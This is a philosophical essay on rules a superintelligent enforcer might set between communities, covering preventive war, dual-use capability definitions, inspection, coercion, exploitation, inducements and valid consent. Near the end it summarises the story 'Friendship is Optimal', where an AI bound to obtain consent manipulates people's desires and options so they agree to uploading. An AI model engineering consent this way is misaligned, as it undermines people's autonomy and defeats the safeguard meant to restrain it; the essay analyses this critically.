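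David Luban argues in *Preventive War* (2004) that letting every state wage preventive war would produce many wars, some of them by mistake. If A may attack because B is arming, B may attack because A is arming, which gives each more reason to fear the other. Luban makes a limited exception for attacks on rogue states, which combine a violent record and a militaristic ideology with growing power. With a single enforcer, A and B would have less reason to attack each other out of fear, but they would have reason to fear the enforcer's mistakes and would disagree about which of them was the rogue state.

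Nozick reaches a similar result without using probability. He says X may attack in self-defence if Y has started a countdown on a device that has a small chance of conquering X. But he says X may not attack if Y is only arming, even if neutral experts put the chance of an eventual attack at the same figure. After starting the countdown, Y has nothing more to do, whereas if Y is only arming, nothing happens to X unless Y makes a further decision to do wrong, which it has not yet made.

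This protects people who would never have attacked, and it explains why punishing them seems unfair. Nozick considers the objection that the threatened side may be too weak to resist once the other side decides to do wrong. He holds to his principle as long as the other side has good reasons to arm and has not committed itself to any wrong. The principle looks reckless if that later decision could end every community. The enforcer might then restrain the communities that are arming, but Nozick would at least require it to compensate them, as he does anyone who locks up dangerous people before they have done anything. He imagines a fenced resort with hotels and recreation. On those terms, the enforcer would owe something to all 110 flagged communities, including the 10 that were building weapons, until it could tell which ones those were.

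### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed three of the sites. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Most power reactors need less than 5 per cent, and weapons usually use about 90. Israel said it could not safely wait, but in March that year the American director of national intelligence had testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

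The strikes are hard to defend under Webster's test, since Iran had no finished weapon to use. They are easier to defend under Walzer's. Iran's leaders had been openly hostile to Israel for decades, and defenders could say that enrichment was active preparation and that a completed bomb would be much harder to deal with. Critics could reply that Iran was keeping its options open, and that a state may get close to a bomb to bargain or to deter an attack. Under Nozick's principle, much depends on whether Iran's government had already decided.

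The strikes damaged the equipment but also reduced what outsiders knew. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in July 2025, and the agency's inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. Israel and the United States attacked again in February 2026, in a much wider campaign. Nobody can observe what Iran would have done if left alone, and both sides can claim that later events proved them right. An enforcer would face the same difficulty after every successful strike, because the attack it meant to prevent would never happen.

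### What counts as a dangerous capability

Iran's centrifuges could make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Work with both peaceful and military uses is called dual-use, and whether a rule against dangerous capabilities restricts it depends on how the rule defines those capabilities.

The simplest definition is a list of banned equipment. Inspectors can count centrifuges and fermenters, and every community knows in advance what it may own. But the list would forbid a hospital's fermenter along with a poisoner's, and it would miss any weapon its writers had not imagined. A's engineers could also build an unlisted machine that does the same job as a banned one.

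A definition based on knowledge would apply earlier, since a group that knows how to make a plague may need only ordinary equipment. It would also do the most damage to peaceful work. In an epidemic, B needs doctors who know how the virus spreads, and they can't unlearn it afterward. Such a rule might also stop a scientist from leaving A, because she would take the forbidden capability with her.

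The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. It treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds them in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Factories can therefore go on using chlorine, and the rule covers poisons that nobody had invented when governments signed the treaty. But purposes can change quickly: community A might build up an enormous stock of pesticide with no hostile intent, then elect a new council that decides to use it as a weapon.

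The enforcer could instead judge by effects, and forbid any community to hold anything able to kill, say, 10,000 outsiders within a day. This rule would cover new inventions and leave harmless laboratories alone. But it would also forbid a large dam above a populated valley, whatever its owners intend, and it would make A's compliance depend on its neighbours. If B lets vaccination lapse, a sample in A's freezer may become a forbidden weapon even though A has done nothing to it.

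The best definition depends on how it will be used. A list of equipment is a reasonable way to decide where to look, since a mistake leads only to an unnecessary visit. Before using force, the enforcer should also require evidence of a large effect and of a purpose that no peaceful project would explain.

### Inspection

Existing treaties work partly this way. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to let the IAEA check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare the material with the state's accounts, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They try to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium, before anyone has time to build one. A state can keep its reactor and its uranium as long as its accounts match what the inspectors find.

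Inspecting only declared sites worked poorly in Iraq before 1991, because Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in places it had not declared. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further. In addition to routine visits to declared plants, it allows any member to request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. In the treaty's first 25 years no member made such a request, although some accused others of cheating. Governments may have feared that an inspection would find nothing, or that their rivals would demand one in return.

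Inspection can also prevent a mistaken war, if people believe the results. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, found no stockpiles of banned weapons and asked for more time. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and their own search afterwards found no stockpiles either.

Inspecting all 110 flagged communities would inconvenience about 100 innocent ones, while bombing all 110 would kill people in those innocent communities. A common objection to inspectors is that they may be spies. An enforcer could avoid this by examining A's laboratory and telling B only whether it had found a weapon, so A would keep its trade secrets. A's people would still have to accept an uninvited inspection inside their boundary.

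Some communities may refuse inspection. They may be hiding a weapon, but they may also be religious orders that admit no strangers. An enforcer that treated every refusal as proof of a weapon would end up attacking harmless communities. It could first watch from outside and stop deliveries of uranium or dangerous chemicals, which would hinder a weapons laboratory while barely affecting a religious order.

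## Threats, offers and exploitation

Community A may be able to get all of B's members to leave without using a weapon, either by making life in A more attractive to them or by making life in B worse. Most people would want the enforcer to allow offers and forbid threats, but the two can take the same form. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company selling a cure. Both attach a consequence to a choice, but they differ in what would have happened to the listener otherwise.

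### Nozick and the slave

The modern debate began with Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969). Roughly, he held that one person coerces another by announcing that he will make a choice less attractive, if the other believes him and gives up that choice at least partly because of it. This definition leaves out direct force, so dragging a community's members across the border would be aggression but not coercion. It also leaves out threats that fail. Excluding failed threats makes sense when a court is deciding whether to excuse what someone did under pressure, but an enforcer should be able to act before anyone gives in.

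According to Nozick, a threat would make its recipient worse off than in the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and an offer would make him better off. But "expected" can mean either what we predict or what morality requires. Suppose an owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some unpleasant job. This is an offer compared with what we would predict, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should be beating the slave at all.

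When the two standards disagree, Nozick uses whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the owner is threatening him. In another of Nozick's cases, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 demands that the addict also perform an unpleasant task. We may suppose that the dealer morally ought not to supply the drug, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so the dealer is also making a threat.

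However, we can't decide every case by preferences alone. Michael Gorr wanted to, but his critics answer that many workers would like to be paid without working. By his test, an employer who says "work or I will stop paying you" would be coercing them.

### Wertheimer's two tests

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer relies on rights instead. In *Coercion* (1987), he surveys how American courts treat contracts, plea bargains, searches and medical consent, and finds two tests in their reasoning. One is whether the proposal was wrongful, meaning that if the recipient refused, the speaker would make her worse off than she has a right to be. The other is whether she had any reasonable alternative to giving in.

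Both tests are necessary. "Sleep with me or I will fire you" is a wrongful proposal, whereas "do your job or I will fire you" is not, even if losing the job would be equally disastrous. Kiener's *Coercion* describes someone who threatens to trample a man's flowers unless the man kills somebody. This threat is wrongful, but the man has an acceptable alternative, which is to lose his flowers.

Kiener also reports the objection that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing the gunman, even if the threat is lawful. On Wertheimer's account, an enforcer with just rules would never coerce anyone. This sounds odd, but a framework rule against coercion needs a restriction of this kind, or it would forbid the enforcer from enforcing it.

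*Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) makes a more damaging objection to defining coercion in terms of rights. People argue about whether capitalists coerce their workers because they hope the answer will help show whether capitalism is just. On that definition, they have to settle what is just first, and by then nobody will care whether to call it coercion. So the enforcer still needs a list of what communities owe each other, even if it bans coercion.

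### A blocks the road

Suppose B's members live at a level of 25 on some agreed scale of well-being. A blocks the road by which they sell their grain to community C, and they fall to 10. A then invites anyone in B to join it and live at 20. Someone who refuses stays at 10, and whether that makes her worse off depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Level | A's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| B when A issues the invitation | 10 | Offer |
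| B before A blocked the road | 25 | Threat |
| What A owes B, if A had no right to block the road | 25 | Threat |
| What A owes B, if A had that right | 10 | Offer |

If community A told community B "join us or we will block the road", that would clearly be a threat. A can get the same result by blocking the road without saying anything and inviting B to join a month later. An enforcer that examined only the invitation and B's situation at the time would miss that A had created that situation.

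Zimmerman would call the invitation a coercive offer. He accepts that the slave owner and A both make genuine offers, since their recipients would rather have the proposal than not. But he considers an offer coercive if the person making it actively prevents the recipient from being in a feasible situation that she would strongly prefer. Here that situation is an open road and a level of 25. His test doesn't depend on whether A had a right to the road.

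Now suppose A offers 30 instead of 20. Anyone who refuses is still 15 below her old level, so the invitation is still a threat by the earlier baseline. When Zimmerman applies his idea to wages, he asks whether the blocked alternative would be better than the terms on offer. Here the alternative is worth 25, which is less than 30, so the invitation would pass his test. This is hard on members of B who wouldn't leave whatever A offered, because A has taken 15 from them and given them nothing they want.

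The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that in cases like these the coercion, if there is any, lies in whatever keeps people from a better position. This suggests that the enforcer should reopen the road and allow the invitation. Banning only the invitation would leave B's members at 10 with one fewer way out.

The enforcer can do this only if A had no right to block the road. It would find it harder to object if A had merely stopped buying B's grain. Harry Frankfurt pointed out that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they were before, but is only making them a poorer offer. Zimmerman agrees, as long as the customers can get a better price elsewhere. He is inclined to say that a seller who quietly corners the market in penicillin coerces his customers, but that a seller whose rivals' stocks were destroyed by accident only exploits them.

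A's intentions may matter too. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who bring a serious charge and then offer a plea bargain. The first thinks he can prove the charge, while the second knows he probably can't and brings it to frighten the defendant. Only the second prosecutor's offer seems coercive to Zimmerman. If A closed the road to repair a bridge and only afterwards thought of recruiting, it resembles the first prosecutor. An enforcer might be able to tell why A closed the road, but A could make that harder by having one office close roads and another, which doesn't know about the closures, send invitations.

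### B ruins itself

Suppose instead that the road stays open and B falls from 25 to 10 because its council let everyone eat the seed grain. A makes the same offer of 20. B's members face the same choice as before, but A is clearly not threatening them. Their earlier level is therefore a suitable baseline only for losses that A caused.

Zimmerman illustrates the difference with two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man, abandons him on the beach and plans to offer him a miserable job the next day. The rival reaches him first and offers an equally bad job. Zimmerman thinks both would exploit the man but only the kidnapper would coerce him. By this reasoning, A coerces B's members if A blocked their road, but at most exploits them if their own council ruined them.

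Joel Feinberg disagreed. He imagined a lecherous millionaire who offers to pay for life-saving treatment for a poor woman's child if she sleeps with him. The millionaire did not make the child ill, but Feinberg considers the offer coercive because she "has no choice". If life at 10 is unbearable, he would presumably call A's offer coercive too, whoever caused the hunger. "Coercive" may describe how the offer feels, but it would be a bad basis for a ban, since the enforcer would block the offers that desperate people most need.

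Wertheimer's account gives a more useful answer, though it also requires deciding what duties communities have. If A owes its neighbours famine relief, then reserving food for people who join would leave the others worse off than they have a right to be. Suppose people need 12 to stay healthy. The enforcer could require A to bring everyone in B up to 12 unconditionally, and let A offer 20 to those who move. The International Court of Justice took a similar position in the Nicaragua case when it required humanitarian aid to go to everyone in need.

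Responsibility is harder to assign when a loss has mixed causes. B's council may have eaten its seed grain because A's traders had promised to sell it more every spring, and the traders then broke that promise. Someone has to decide how much of the loss of 15 A caused.

### Beneficial exploitation

Exploiting people, in the sense that concerns moral philosophers, means taking unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a seller who charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than if the seller had never come along, because the water saves her life, but worse off than if he had charged a fair price.

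Suppose each newcomer from B is worth 30 to A, and would live at a level of 10 if she stayed at home. Any terms between 10 and 30 benefit both sides, leaving a gain of 20 to divide. If A offers 12, the newcomer gains 2 and A gains 18. This unequal split does not seem to be what would make the offer exploitative, because a victim of exploitation can gain more than the exploiter. The hiker seems a clear victim, yet she gains far more from her bargain than the seller does, because her life is worth more to her than $1,000.

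Wertheimer considers a deal fair if its terms match what the two sides would have agreed to in a hypothetical competitive market. John Locke similarly thought a merchant could fairly sell corn at the high market price in a town near famine, but could not charge a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually cost 100. If several communities wanted B's members, they would bid well above 12, so A's offer would be unfair. But if B's collapse sent thousands of people looking for homes at once, the market terms might be 12, and A could defend its offer.

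Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* reports Ruth Sample's complaint that this criterion is conservative. Sample holds that people exploit others when they gain from dealing with them in a way that fails to respect their value, for example by ignoring their basic needs or profiting from an injustice they have suffered. By this standard, an offer of 12 could be exploitative whatever other communities were bidding. The enforcer would also have to know what respecting people's value requires, and a community of monks and a community of merchants will disagree about that.

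According to a well-known argument, the enforcer should not interfere at all. A has no duty to admit anyone from B. If A admits a woman on terms that leave her at 12 instead of 10, both she and A are better off, and she has agreed to it. If A may leave her at 10, it seems strange that helping her a little should be wrong. Wertheimer discusses this as the nonworseness claim, that a beneficial and consensual exchange can't be morally worse than no exchange.

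One reply is that an act can be wrong even if its result is better than that of doing nothing. In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), Joe Horton imagines a building about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, or you can save one or both of them at the cost of your arms. You may do nothing, but it would be wrong to save only one. Likewise, A may stay out of B's troubles, but if it gets involved and could easily offer 20, it shouldn't offer 12. The reply seems right about the children, but in practice it could have a perverse effect, because A might admit nobody in order to avoid doing wrong.

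A different objection is that rules change what people offer. If the enforcer set a minimum of 20, A would still gain 10 from each newcomer and would probably pay it, so newcomers would not have to choose between 12 and nothing. But if a newcomer is worth only 18 to A, the same minimum prevents an exchange that would have helped both sides. The enforcer might know these figures, and could then set the minimum much better than a human government could.

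The superintelligence should also consider what A does beforehand. If A can hire B's members at 12 after a famine, it has little reason to warn B's council about the seed grain. The nonworseness claim is persuasive for a single rescue that nobody foresaw, but much less persuasive for a permanent rule that lets communities profit from their neighbours' disasters.

### Doctors, fares and a rush for the door

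A can also recruit from a community that is doing well. Suppose B has 1,000 members and four doctors, and A persuades three of the doctors to leave by doubling their pay. Nobody has threatened or exploited the doctors, but their patients, who took no part in the exchange, are worse off.

Philosophers disagree about what the doctors owe. In *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), Gillian Brock argues that a poor state may sometimes tax skilled emigrants or require a period of service first, while Michael Blake denies that it may stop people from leaving so that it can use their talents. The World Health Organization's voluntary code of 2010 instead puts the burden on recruiters, discouraging countries from actively recruiting in developing countries that are critically short of health workers. Britain follows the code by barring active recruitment in countries on a red list, though a nurse there may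 still apply for a British job on her own initiative. The enforcer could copy this rule to protect B without preventing anyone from leaving, but it would have to decide what counts as recruitment, including whether a letter from a former colleague does.

Recruitment doesn't always drain a community of skills. Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides found that when the United States changed its visas for foreign nurses, so many Filipinos trained in the hope of leaving that the Philippines licensed nine additional nurses for each one who emigrated. B could hope for a similar result only if it can train people quickly and most of them stay.

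Paying people to move isn't necessarily a bribe either. Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak offered randomly chosen households in rural Bangladesh $8.50, about the price of a bus fare, if someone went away to work during the hungry season. The money led 22 per cent of households to send a migrant, and their families ate better. Households that had received the offer were also more likely to send someone in later years, without payment. These migrants went home again, whereas A may want its recruits to stay, but the experiment supports Bader's point that people can be stuck somewhere because they lack a small sum of money.

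A more aggressive recruiter can exploit the members' fear that others will leave. Suppose B's irrigation needs 600 people to run it. With all 1,000 members present, everyone has a living standard of 25, but if fewer than 600 remain, theirs falls to 10. A offers 20 to the first 401 people who join and 11 to anyone later. Every member would rather stay at 25 than move for 20, but a member who expects 401 people to leave will want to be one of them, and she knows the others are reasoning the same way. B could empty in a week even though all its members wanted it to survive and A threatened nobody.

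Mesa Petroleum used this tactic in 1985 when it bid for the oil company Unocal, offering cash for enough shares to gain control and riskier securities for the rest. The Delaware Supreme Court called such two-tier bids coercive, because shareholders sell early for fear of getting something worse if they wait. American rules now require a bidder to keep a tender offer open for at least 20 business days and to pay everyone who accepts it the same price. A similar rule would protect B. If A's offer of 20 stayed open to everyone indefinitely, members would lose nothing by waiting, and most would stay at 25.

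### Offers too good to think about

Some people worry that a large enough offer stops its recipient from thinking clearly. Medical researchers call this undue inducement. The *Belmont Report* (1979) shaped American rules on research with human subjects. It distinguishes coercion, which uses a threat of harm, from undue influence through an "excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward", but it doesn't define how large a reward must be to count as excessive.

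The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argues that the worry about paying research volunteers is mostly mistaken. High salaries also get people to do things they would not otherwise do, he argues, and nobody objects. He considers an inducement undue only if it leads people to use bad judgment and take a serious, unreasonable risk. Since an ethics committee should already have rejected any study with such risks, he concludes that the payment can do no harm. Critics answer that the committee considers the risk to typical volunteers, while someone with a weak heart may face a much greater risk and hide the condition to get the money.

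Several experiments have tested whether payment makes people overlook risk. In 2004 Scott Halpern and colleagues described imaginary drug trials to 126 patients with high blood pressure. The trials paid $100, $1,000 or $2,000 and varied in their risk of side effects. Patients were more willing to join for more money and less willing when the risk was higher, but more money did not significantly weaken the effect of risk. The same year, John Bentley and Paul Thacker gave 270 pharmacy students descriptions of studies with three levels of risk and payments of $350, $800 or $1,800. High pay didn't seem to make the students overlook the risks either, but it did make them more willing to hide activities that the studies prohibited.

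These choices were hypothetical, but in 2021 Halpern's group published two experiments that offered patients real money to join real trials. In a trial about giving up smoking, 22 per cent of patients agreed to join for no payment, 36 per cent for $200 and 47 per cent for $500. In a trial about walking more, payments of up to $300 made no clear difference to enrolment. The researchers did not find in either experiment that money made people less sensitive to risk, or that they spent less time reading about it. But both trials were fairly safe, so there was little risk to overlook.

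High pay can make people more wary. Cynthia Cryder and colleagues found in 2010 that people judged a study to be riskier when it paid more, and spent longer looking at information about its risks. But the economist Sandro Ambuehl found that money also affects which information people choose. He offered participants $3 or $30 to eat insects and let them pick a video for or against doing so. Those offered $30 were more likely to pick the encouraging one. Ambuehl points out that this can be rational, since people lose more by wrongly refusing $30 than $3.

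The evidence gives little support for a general ceiling on payments, but it comes from people who were deciding about a few weeks of their lives and had been told the dangers in writing. Someone who moves to A may be giving up her home, her family and her religion, and no committee has inspected A beforehand. If the offer of a free house makes her look for reasons to go, A's own brochures will give her many.

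### Terms for a rule

A rule on inducements would have to specify at least the following:

- the baseline for judging a proposal, including how far back the enforcer looks and which of B's losses it attributes to A;
- what A must give B's members whether or not they join, such as food in a famine;
- whether there are minimum terms for newcomers, and who calculates them;
- whether A may approach people with scarce skills or must wait for them to apply;
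- how long an offer must stay open, and whether latecomers get the same terms;
- whether a newcomer who regrets moving can go home, and what she must repay if she does.

The last item may protect people dazzled by an offer better than a ceiling would. If A can demand its house back with ten years' rent, a woman who discovers her mistake after a month can't afford to correct it.

B's council will probably ask for a ceiling anyway and say it wants to protect its members' judgment. Its other reason is that a ceiling limits competition from A. If A can offer B's members no more than 26, the council can keep most of them by providing 25, even when A would have been willing to give them 40.

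## What makes consent valid

When somebody in B accepts an offer from A, their consent can make permissible what would otherwise be a wrong. Without consent, a surgeon's cut is an assault and a dinner guest is a trespasser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that people consent to an act under a particular description. If B's council invites A's doctors to treat a fever, the invitation doesn't cover baptising the patients.

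Consent has this effect only if it is valid. The person must be competent to decide, understand what she is agreeing to and agree voluntarily. Coerced agreement is not voluntary. Most writers also require some sign of agreement.

### Autonomous authorisation

Medical ethicists have worked on these conditions the most. They usually list disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, argue that this list reflects the concerns of hospitals and courts and is a poor definition. A surgeon who needs an operation may understand it perfectly although nobody has disclosed anything to her. They define informed consent instead as "autonomous authorization", which a person gives if she:

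- substantially understands the proposal;
- is substantially free from control by others;
- acts intentionally;
- authorises someone to go ahead.

Authorising an act differs from submitting to it. Someone who authorises an act uses her own authority to give another person the right to do it, and takes on some responsibility for the result. A child who lets the school principal spank him submits without giving permission. Similarly, if community B's elders ordered everyone to move to community A, many might obey without authorising the move.

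Faden and Beauchamp distinguish autonomous consent from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, Carol is nineteen and her twin sister needs a kidney after a car crash. Carol has expected this for years, understands the operation and agrees to donate. But their state sets the age of consent to surgery at twenty-one, so her consent is autonomous but legally ineffective. A patient who signs a form without reading it may give legally effective consent that isn't autonomous. Institutions rely on ages, signatures, witnesses and waiting periods because they can check them.

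A superintelligence might be able to check understanding directly, and so accept Carol's decision and reject the unread form. But then A could not tell whether its agreement with a newcomer was valid until the superintelligence had examined her mind, which she might not want.

The enforcer would also need to know how much a person has to understand for her consent to be valid. Medical law has used three standards for disclosure: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable person would want to know, and what this particular person would want to know. Under the professional standard, community A's recruiters would decide among themselves what to leave out. The reasonable-person standard is hard to apply when communities differ so much, since a merchant would ask about taxes and a member of community B might ask who will pray over her grave. The individual standard seems best,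 and a superintelligence could apply it more easily than a busy doctor can.

A refusal needs much less than consent does to be valid. If a patient turns down an operation because she has misunderstood it, doctors still may not force it on her. The enforcer can therefore accept B's refusals without testing anyone's understanding, and scrutinize only B's agreements.

### Willing but silent

Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) argue that the state of mind is enough. They are responding to Tom Dougherty, who thinks that consent has to be communicated, as a promise does. In *What Does 'Consent' Mean?*, Schulhofer finds little agreement on this question in American criminal law. He argues that consent is something people do, though not necessarily in words.

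Suppose a woman in B has decided to move to A but has not told anyone. A's men then carry her off, without knowing or caring that she is willing. They have kidnapped her if consent requires communication. If consent is an attitude, they have still behaved very badly, but they have not taken her without her consent.

Human courts can see only conduct, so they have to infer attitudes from it. An enforcer that could read minds would have to choose whether valid consent requires a willing attitude, an outward sign such as saying "yes", or both. I think it should require a sign, because people want many things that they have decided not to do, and a sign lets them control when a wish takes effect. It should also require willingness, because a "yes" without it is worth little.

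The enforcer should also distinguish consent from a prediction of consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that algorithms may one day reliably predict which treatments patients would be glad to have had. Even if the enforcer were 99.9 per cent sure that a woman would agree to move, she would not yet have authorised anyone to move her.

### Consenting to a conversion

Some choices are hard to understand beforehand, however much anyone discloses. In the first chapter of *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it, love it and urge you to join them, but they say a human can't understand what it is like. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn in no other way and changes what you care about most. Your friends' advice doesn't settle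 whether you should join them, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* lists religious conversion among its real examples of such experiences. Suppose a woman in B rates her present life at 25 and life as a believer in A at 10. After converting, she would rate her new life at 40 and her old one at 5. Staying is better by her present values, but going is better by the values she would have after converting. If A shows her a survey in which 95 per cent of converts are glad they came, the survey covers only ratings made after conversion, and it may omit converts who have since left.

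Paul suggests choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become. Other philosophers doubt that we are so ignorant. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling knows something about being a parent, and Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination can build up gradually from familiar experiences to strange ones. A month in A would presumably teach the woman a good deal, but it might also convert her. In *The Paradox of Empathy*, Paul (2021) discusses the danger that being open to new evidence may expose a person to changes that corrupt her mind.

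Conversion can also happen slowly. A's recruiters may invite the woman to supper, then to sing in a choir, then to a festival. She can stop at any point, which is an advantage over the vampire's bite. But each time she decides whether to continue, she has already changed a little, and she may never actually decide whether to become a believer.

On one permissive view of medical consent, a patient can validly consent if she knows that her understanding is poor and wants to go ahead anyway. This seems right to me, since otherwise hardly anyone could consent to having a first child. But the view is still disputed, and *Transient or transformative?* questions whether patients can validly consent to therapy with psychedelic drugs, which may change their values in ways they can't foresee. On the permissive view, A may convert the woman if it has told her plainly that she may come to want different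 things and she accepts that.

### Agreements with no way back

Whether a person understood what she agreed to matters more if she can't change her mind later. Some agreements are irrevocable only because other people will enforce them. John Stuart Mill thought that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, while Nozick thought a free system would allow it. Medical ethics is closer to Mill, since a volunteer can't sign away her right to quit a clinical trial. The framework rules would have to follow Mill too, because if members could waive the right to leave, a community could make every newcomer waive it on arrival.

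Other acts, such as sterilisation or death, are irrevocable because nobody can undo them. The enforcer can only slow these down, for example by requiring the person to agree three times over a year. That would screen out decisions made on impulse or in passing despair, but not a steady wish that somebody else had spent years encouraging.

People sometimes want to bind themselves in advance. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals as he ages, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her to, and in middle age he does beg her.

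Suppose a convert similarly tells A, "If I ask to go home during my first year, ignore me, because that will be temptation speaking." There is precedent for obeying her instruction, since many legal systems honour instructions that patients leave for their own medical care. But these usually take effect when the patient can no longer decide. The convert can still decide when she asks to go home, and A would be restraining her body, so her later refusal to stay should prevail. The nobleman's case is different because he has given away property, and the peasants may have come to depend on it.

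A later self may also approve of what an earlier self refused. If the enforcer counted gratitude afterwards as consent, A could convert people by force as long as its methods made them grateful.

### Who can say yes for B

Sometimes A wants something that no individual member of B can grant, such as permission to dam a shared river. Somebody then has to consent on B's behalf.

If B's ruler can consent for everyone, A only has to win over one person. A may also try to choose who that person is. In the 1830s American officials wanted the Cherokee lands in the south-east, but the principal chief, John Ross, would not accept their terms. In 1835 the officials signed the Treaty of New Echota with a small group that had no authority from the Cherokee government. Ross presented a protest said to carry more than 15,000 names, but the Senate ratified the treaty, and soldiers later drove the Cherokee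 west.

Under majority rule, A can obtain all of B's territory even if nearly half of B's members object. In June 1948, 44.6 per cent of voters in Newfoundland chose self-government, 41.1 per cent chose to join Canada and 14.3 per cent chose to keep a commission appointed by Britain. A second vote the next month left out the commission, and 52 per cent chose Canada. A majority's consent can therefore depend on who sets the options and the number of rounds. It also depends on who can vote. Suppose 400 of B's 1,000 members favour a merger with A and the rest oppose it. If newcomers may vote, A can win by sending 201 supporters. If B requires a two-thirds majority, A needs to send 800.

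Unanimity protects every member from being outvoted, but it lets A block any decision B's members try to make together. In the Polish parliament of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, a single deputy could end a session and cancel its legislation, and foreign powers found it cheap to bribe one to do so. If B needed everyone's agreement to build a flood wall or expel a spy, A could likewise stop it by bribing one member.

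A founding charter can put some things beyond the reach of rulers and majorities, but A could still obtain whatever the founders granted, so A has an interest in helping to found communities. It might pay for a group of settlers and supply a charter containing a clause, noticed by few of them, that gives A the harbour after fifty years. By then, most of the people bound by the clause would never have agreed to it. Thomas Jefferson thought constitutions should expire after nineteen years for roughly this reason, but a charter that kept expiring would give A regular opportunities to influence the next one.

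None of the four is best for every purpose. If A wants to move a woman or put something in her body, only her own consent should count, whatever her community has decided. For the river, the enforcer could follow whatever procedure B used before A approached B, and count only people who were members then. This would exclude the 201 newcomers, but it would also preserve a dictator's power to sell the river.

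### Manufactured consent

Even when the right person consents, someone else may have shaped that consent. The journalist Walter Lippmann wrote about "the manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922), and thought that advances in its techniques were revolutionising the practice of democracy. Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky borrowed the phrase for *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), where they argued that American news media build support for government and business without any censor, because owners, advertisers, official sources, organised complaints and anti-communism filter the news. In one of their comparisons, leading American outlets gave more coverage to a priest murdered by police in communist Poland than to a hundred religious victims in Latin America combined.

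These writers were concerned with public support for policies. Between communities, the term can cover any agreement that someone obtains by arranging people's information, options or desires. The various ways of doing this raise different problems.

A can select information without telling a single lie. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in 2011 how well this can work even on perfectly rational people. To adapt their example, suppose that 30 of every 100 people in B would be happier in A. Nobody knows who they are, and each person will move only if her chance of being happier is at least half. With no further information, nobody moves. A now offers a personality test. It tells all 30 that they are suited to A, but also tells 30 of the other 70, chosen at random. Of the 60 people with a favourable result, exactly half would be happier:

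30 / (30 + 30) = 0.5

All 60 move, although only 30 would have moved if the test were perfect. A can even publish how its test works. Everyone who moved understood her odds and chose freely, but half of them will be worse off.

Timing can also undermine consent. Lippmann's opening chapter, *The World Outside and the Pictures in Our Heads*, describes an island where English, French and German residents lived together in 1914. The mail steamer came once every sixty days, and in mid-September the residents learned from its captain that their countries had been at war for over six weeks. Nobody had arranged the delay, but someone who knew about the war could have sold a German and an Englishman a joint business in August, and both would have signed willingly.

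A default settles what happens to people who do nothing. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported in 2003 that about 12 per cent of Germans, who had to opt in, had agreed to donate their organs after death, compared with more than 99 per cent of Austrians, who had to opt out. Critics call the Austrian kind of consent a fiction, because silence means agreement only where a convention makes it so. If community A announced that everyone in community B would become a member of A unless they objected by Friday, almost nobody would think that those who stayed silent had consented.

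A can also remove B's alternatives to saying yes, as it did when it blocked B's road. Consent can still be valid when there is only one decent option, as when a dying patient consents to the one unpleasant drug that would save her. The enforcer would again have to ask who took the other options away.

Cultivating desires takes the longest and gives the fewest grounds for objection. Eliana La Ferrara and colleagues found that Brazilian women had fewer children in areas that received a television network whose soap operas mostly showed small families. If B's members watched serials from A in which every admirable character lived in A, some might grow up longing to move there. A could then get their agreement without hiding anything from them or hurrying them.

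### Friendship Is Optimal

*Friendship is Optimal*, a story published online in 2012 by Iceman, combines these methods. In TV Tropes' summary, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on *My Little Pony*, and the game's designer builds an AI version of the character Princess Celestia. The AI's one basic drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". It may upload people's minds into its virtual world only if they agree. It can satisfy their values more fully there, so it works to make them agree.

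The AI knows its players well and can choose the approach most likely to work on each of them. As more people leave, ordinary life outside the game falls apart, so those who remain have less to stay for. Uploading is also transformative and practically irreversible. The makers presumably added the consent requirement to restrain the AI. It rules out seizing people, but it also gives the AI a reason to change what they want and what else they can choose.

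### Judging an agreement by its history

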